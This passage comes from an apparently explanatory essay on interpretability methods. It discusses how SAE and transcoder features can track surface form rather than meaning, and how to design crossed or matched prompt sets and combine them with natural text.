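The same ambiguity affects SAE features. The forum post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* describes a test with matched texts that express the same idea in two or three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The test used 688 texts on seven topics and SAE codes taken from several layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B.

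For each combination of topic and form, the author found specialist features that fired strongly on those texts but rarely on other topics. The lists of the top five specialists for two forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. That means they shared between one and two features out of five, far more than random lists would. Some specialists therefore seem to follow the topic, although the post concludes that they mostly detect form.

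In the full codes, by contrast, texts on the same topic but in different forms were more similar than texts on different topics. The gap in cosine similarity was 0.37 in GPT-2 and 0.13 in Gemma. Silhouette scores were also higher for topic than for form, by 0.04 and 0.08 respectively. The post concludes that full codes cluster by meaning.

The prompt set can't establish that conclusion, because most forms occur in only one topic. Mathematics appears in symbols, words and prose; Python in code and pseudocode; and greetings in Spanish, French and German. Only simple and complex mathematics, which count as two topics, share their forms, so the test has few texts with the same form but different subjects to compare. The silhouette score for form is also lowered because the nearest other form usually belongs to the same topic. A fairer test would use texts about mathematics, cooking and law, with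 each subject written in the same three forms.

Features can be misleading even when their labels seem convincing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma and Liang, 2026) examined features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these features could be activated by inserting a few tokens associated with them into non-reasoning text. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that suppressed them. Many of the features therefore seem to respond to words and patterns that often accompany reasoning.

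Testing a feature on several carefully varied prompts can also correct the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied features from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reproduces the outputs of feed-forward layers. One feature in Gemma 2 2B activated most strongly on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it could have been a detector for the word "is".

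Birardi and Paulo tested the feature on five related sentences. Its strongest activation, about 63, was on the word "the" just before "capital". It also fired on "as" and on other uses of "is", so they labelled it as a feature that makes the model more likely to produce "capital". In one sentence it fired just before "Austin", so it may also cover the names of capitals.

They also tested their labels by suppressing the features labelled for one US state and amplifying those for another, across 2,450 pairs of states. The model switched to the second state's capital in 73% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they changed the same number of random features in the same layers. For painters' first names, the rate was only 19%, so the method works much better in some domains than in others.

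### Designing a set of prompts

The most direct way to separate two properties, such as topic and form, is to cross them, so that every topic occurs in every form. A crossed set also shows whether the effects of topic and form are additive. In the example with four prompts, changing cooking to law shifts the vector by (1, 0) in both forms. If the law command were at (0, 4) instead, the same change would shift commands by (0, 1), so no single topic direction would describe both forms. However, crossing can require many prompts. Five topics in four forms, with ten items per combination and three paraphrases of each item, make 600 prompts.

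Matched pairs take less work when only one property is of interest. Each pair changes that property and keeps the rest of the text fixed, which removes differences in subject. But Noël's directions still depended on the framings around the task texts, even though the task texts were identical. Each side of the comparison therefore needs several wordings, and a study should report the result for each wording as well as the average.

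Paraphrases aren't independent observations. If each item has m versions whose results correlate at ρ, n prompts in total provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, Lee's 85 prompts would count as about 20, and Guda's 224 constrained questions as about 17. Adding new items usually helps more than adding versions of existing ones.

A researcher can test whether a result depends on particular wordings by leaving some out when computing a direction. If it doesn't, a direction computed from three templates should also separate prompts in a fourth. Keeping all versions of an item in the same split, as Lee did, prevents a classifier from succeeding by memorising the item. But this doesn't test new templates if every item uses the same ones, so the strictest test uses both new items and new templates.

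Templates without relevant content make a useful control. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy compared 26 versions of each text: the text alone, five instructions for each of four tasks, and five strings of random words followed by the text. They trained classifiers on the activations of three older models. On toxic comments and film reviews, almost any added text, including random words, improved BERT's results, while added text made GPT-2's worse. Relevant instructions had no consistent advantage across tasks and models. Without the random words, some of BERT's improvement could have looked like an effect of the instructions.

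### Designed prompts and ordinary text

Designed prompts are better for isolating a variable, because topic, form, length and language tend to vary together in ordinary text, even in a large sample. Questions about Python, for example, are more likely to include code than requests for poems are. Designed sets also make rare properties measurable. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand combined a time with a day of the week, finding the 420 such prompts that Bhalla and colleagues used would mean searching about 420,000.

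However, designed prompts can show a structure that hardly matters in use. They also reflect the researcher's own categories. For example, Lee treated it as underdetermined whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, but the model could reasonably organise such cases differently. The shared wording of repeated templates can also create tight groups that ordinary prompts wouldn't form.

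Natural samples show which combinations people use and how often, and they include groups that nobody thought to design. But chatbot messages, web pages and exam questions differ in topic and form, so each source gives a different cloud. Mixing sources can also make prompts cluster by source. This may have happened in the 207-prompt write-up, which combined Wikipedia sentences with several kinds of short test prompts.

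Designed prompts and ordinary prompts work best together. After finding a direction with designed prompts, a researcher can measure how much the representations of ordinary prompts vary along it. If they vary by 0.05 along that direction and by 1 along the main axes, the direction may be real but will hardly affect which ordinary prompts are neighbours. It could still affect the model's answers, but testing that would require an intervention.

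The reverse procedure is to start with a cluster found in ordinary text and change its prompts one property at a time. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found a cluster of "What is" questions in German. Translating those questions into English would change the language but keep the form, while rewriting them as German commands would change the form but keep the language. If only the translated prompts leave the cluster, it depends on language, and if both sets leave, it depends on the combination of language and form.
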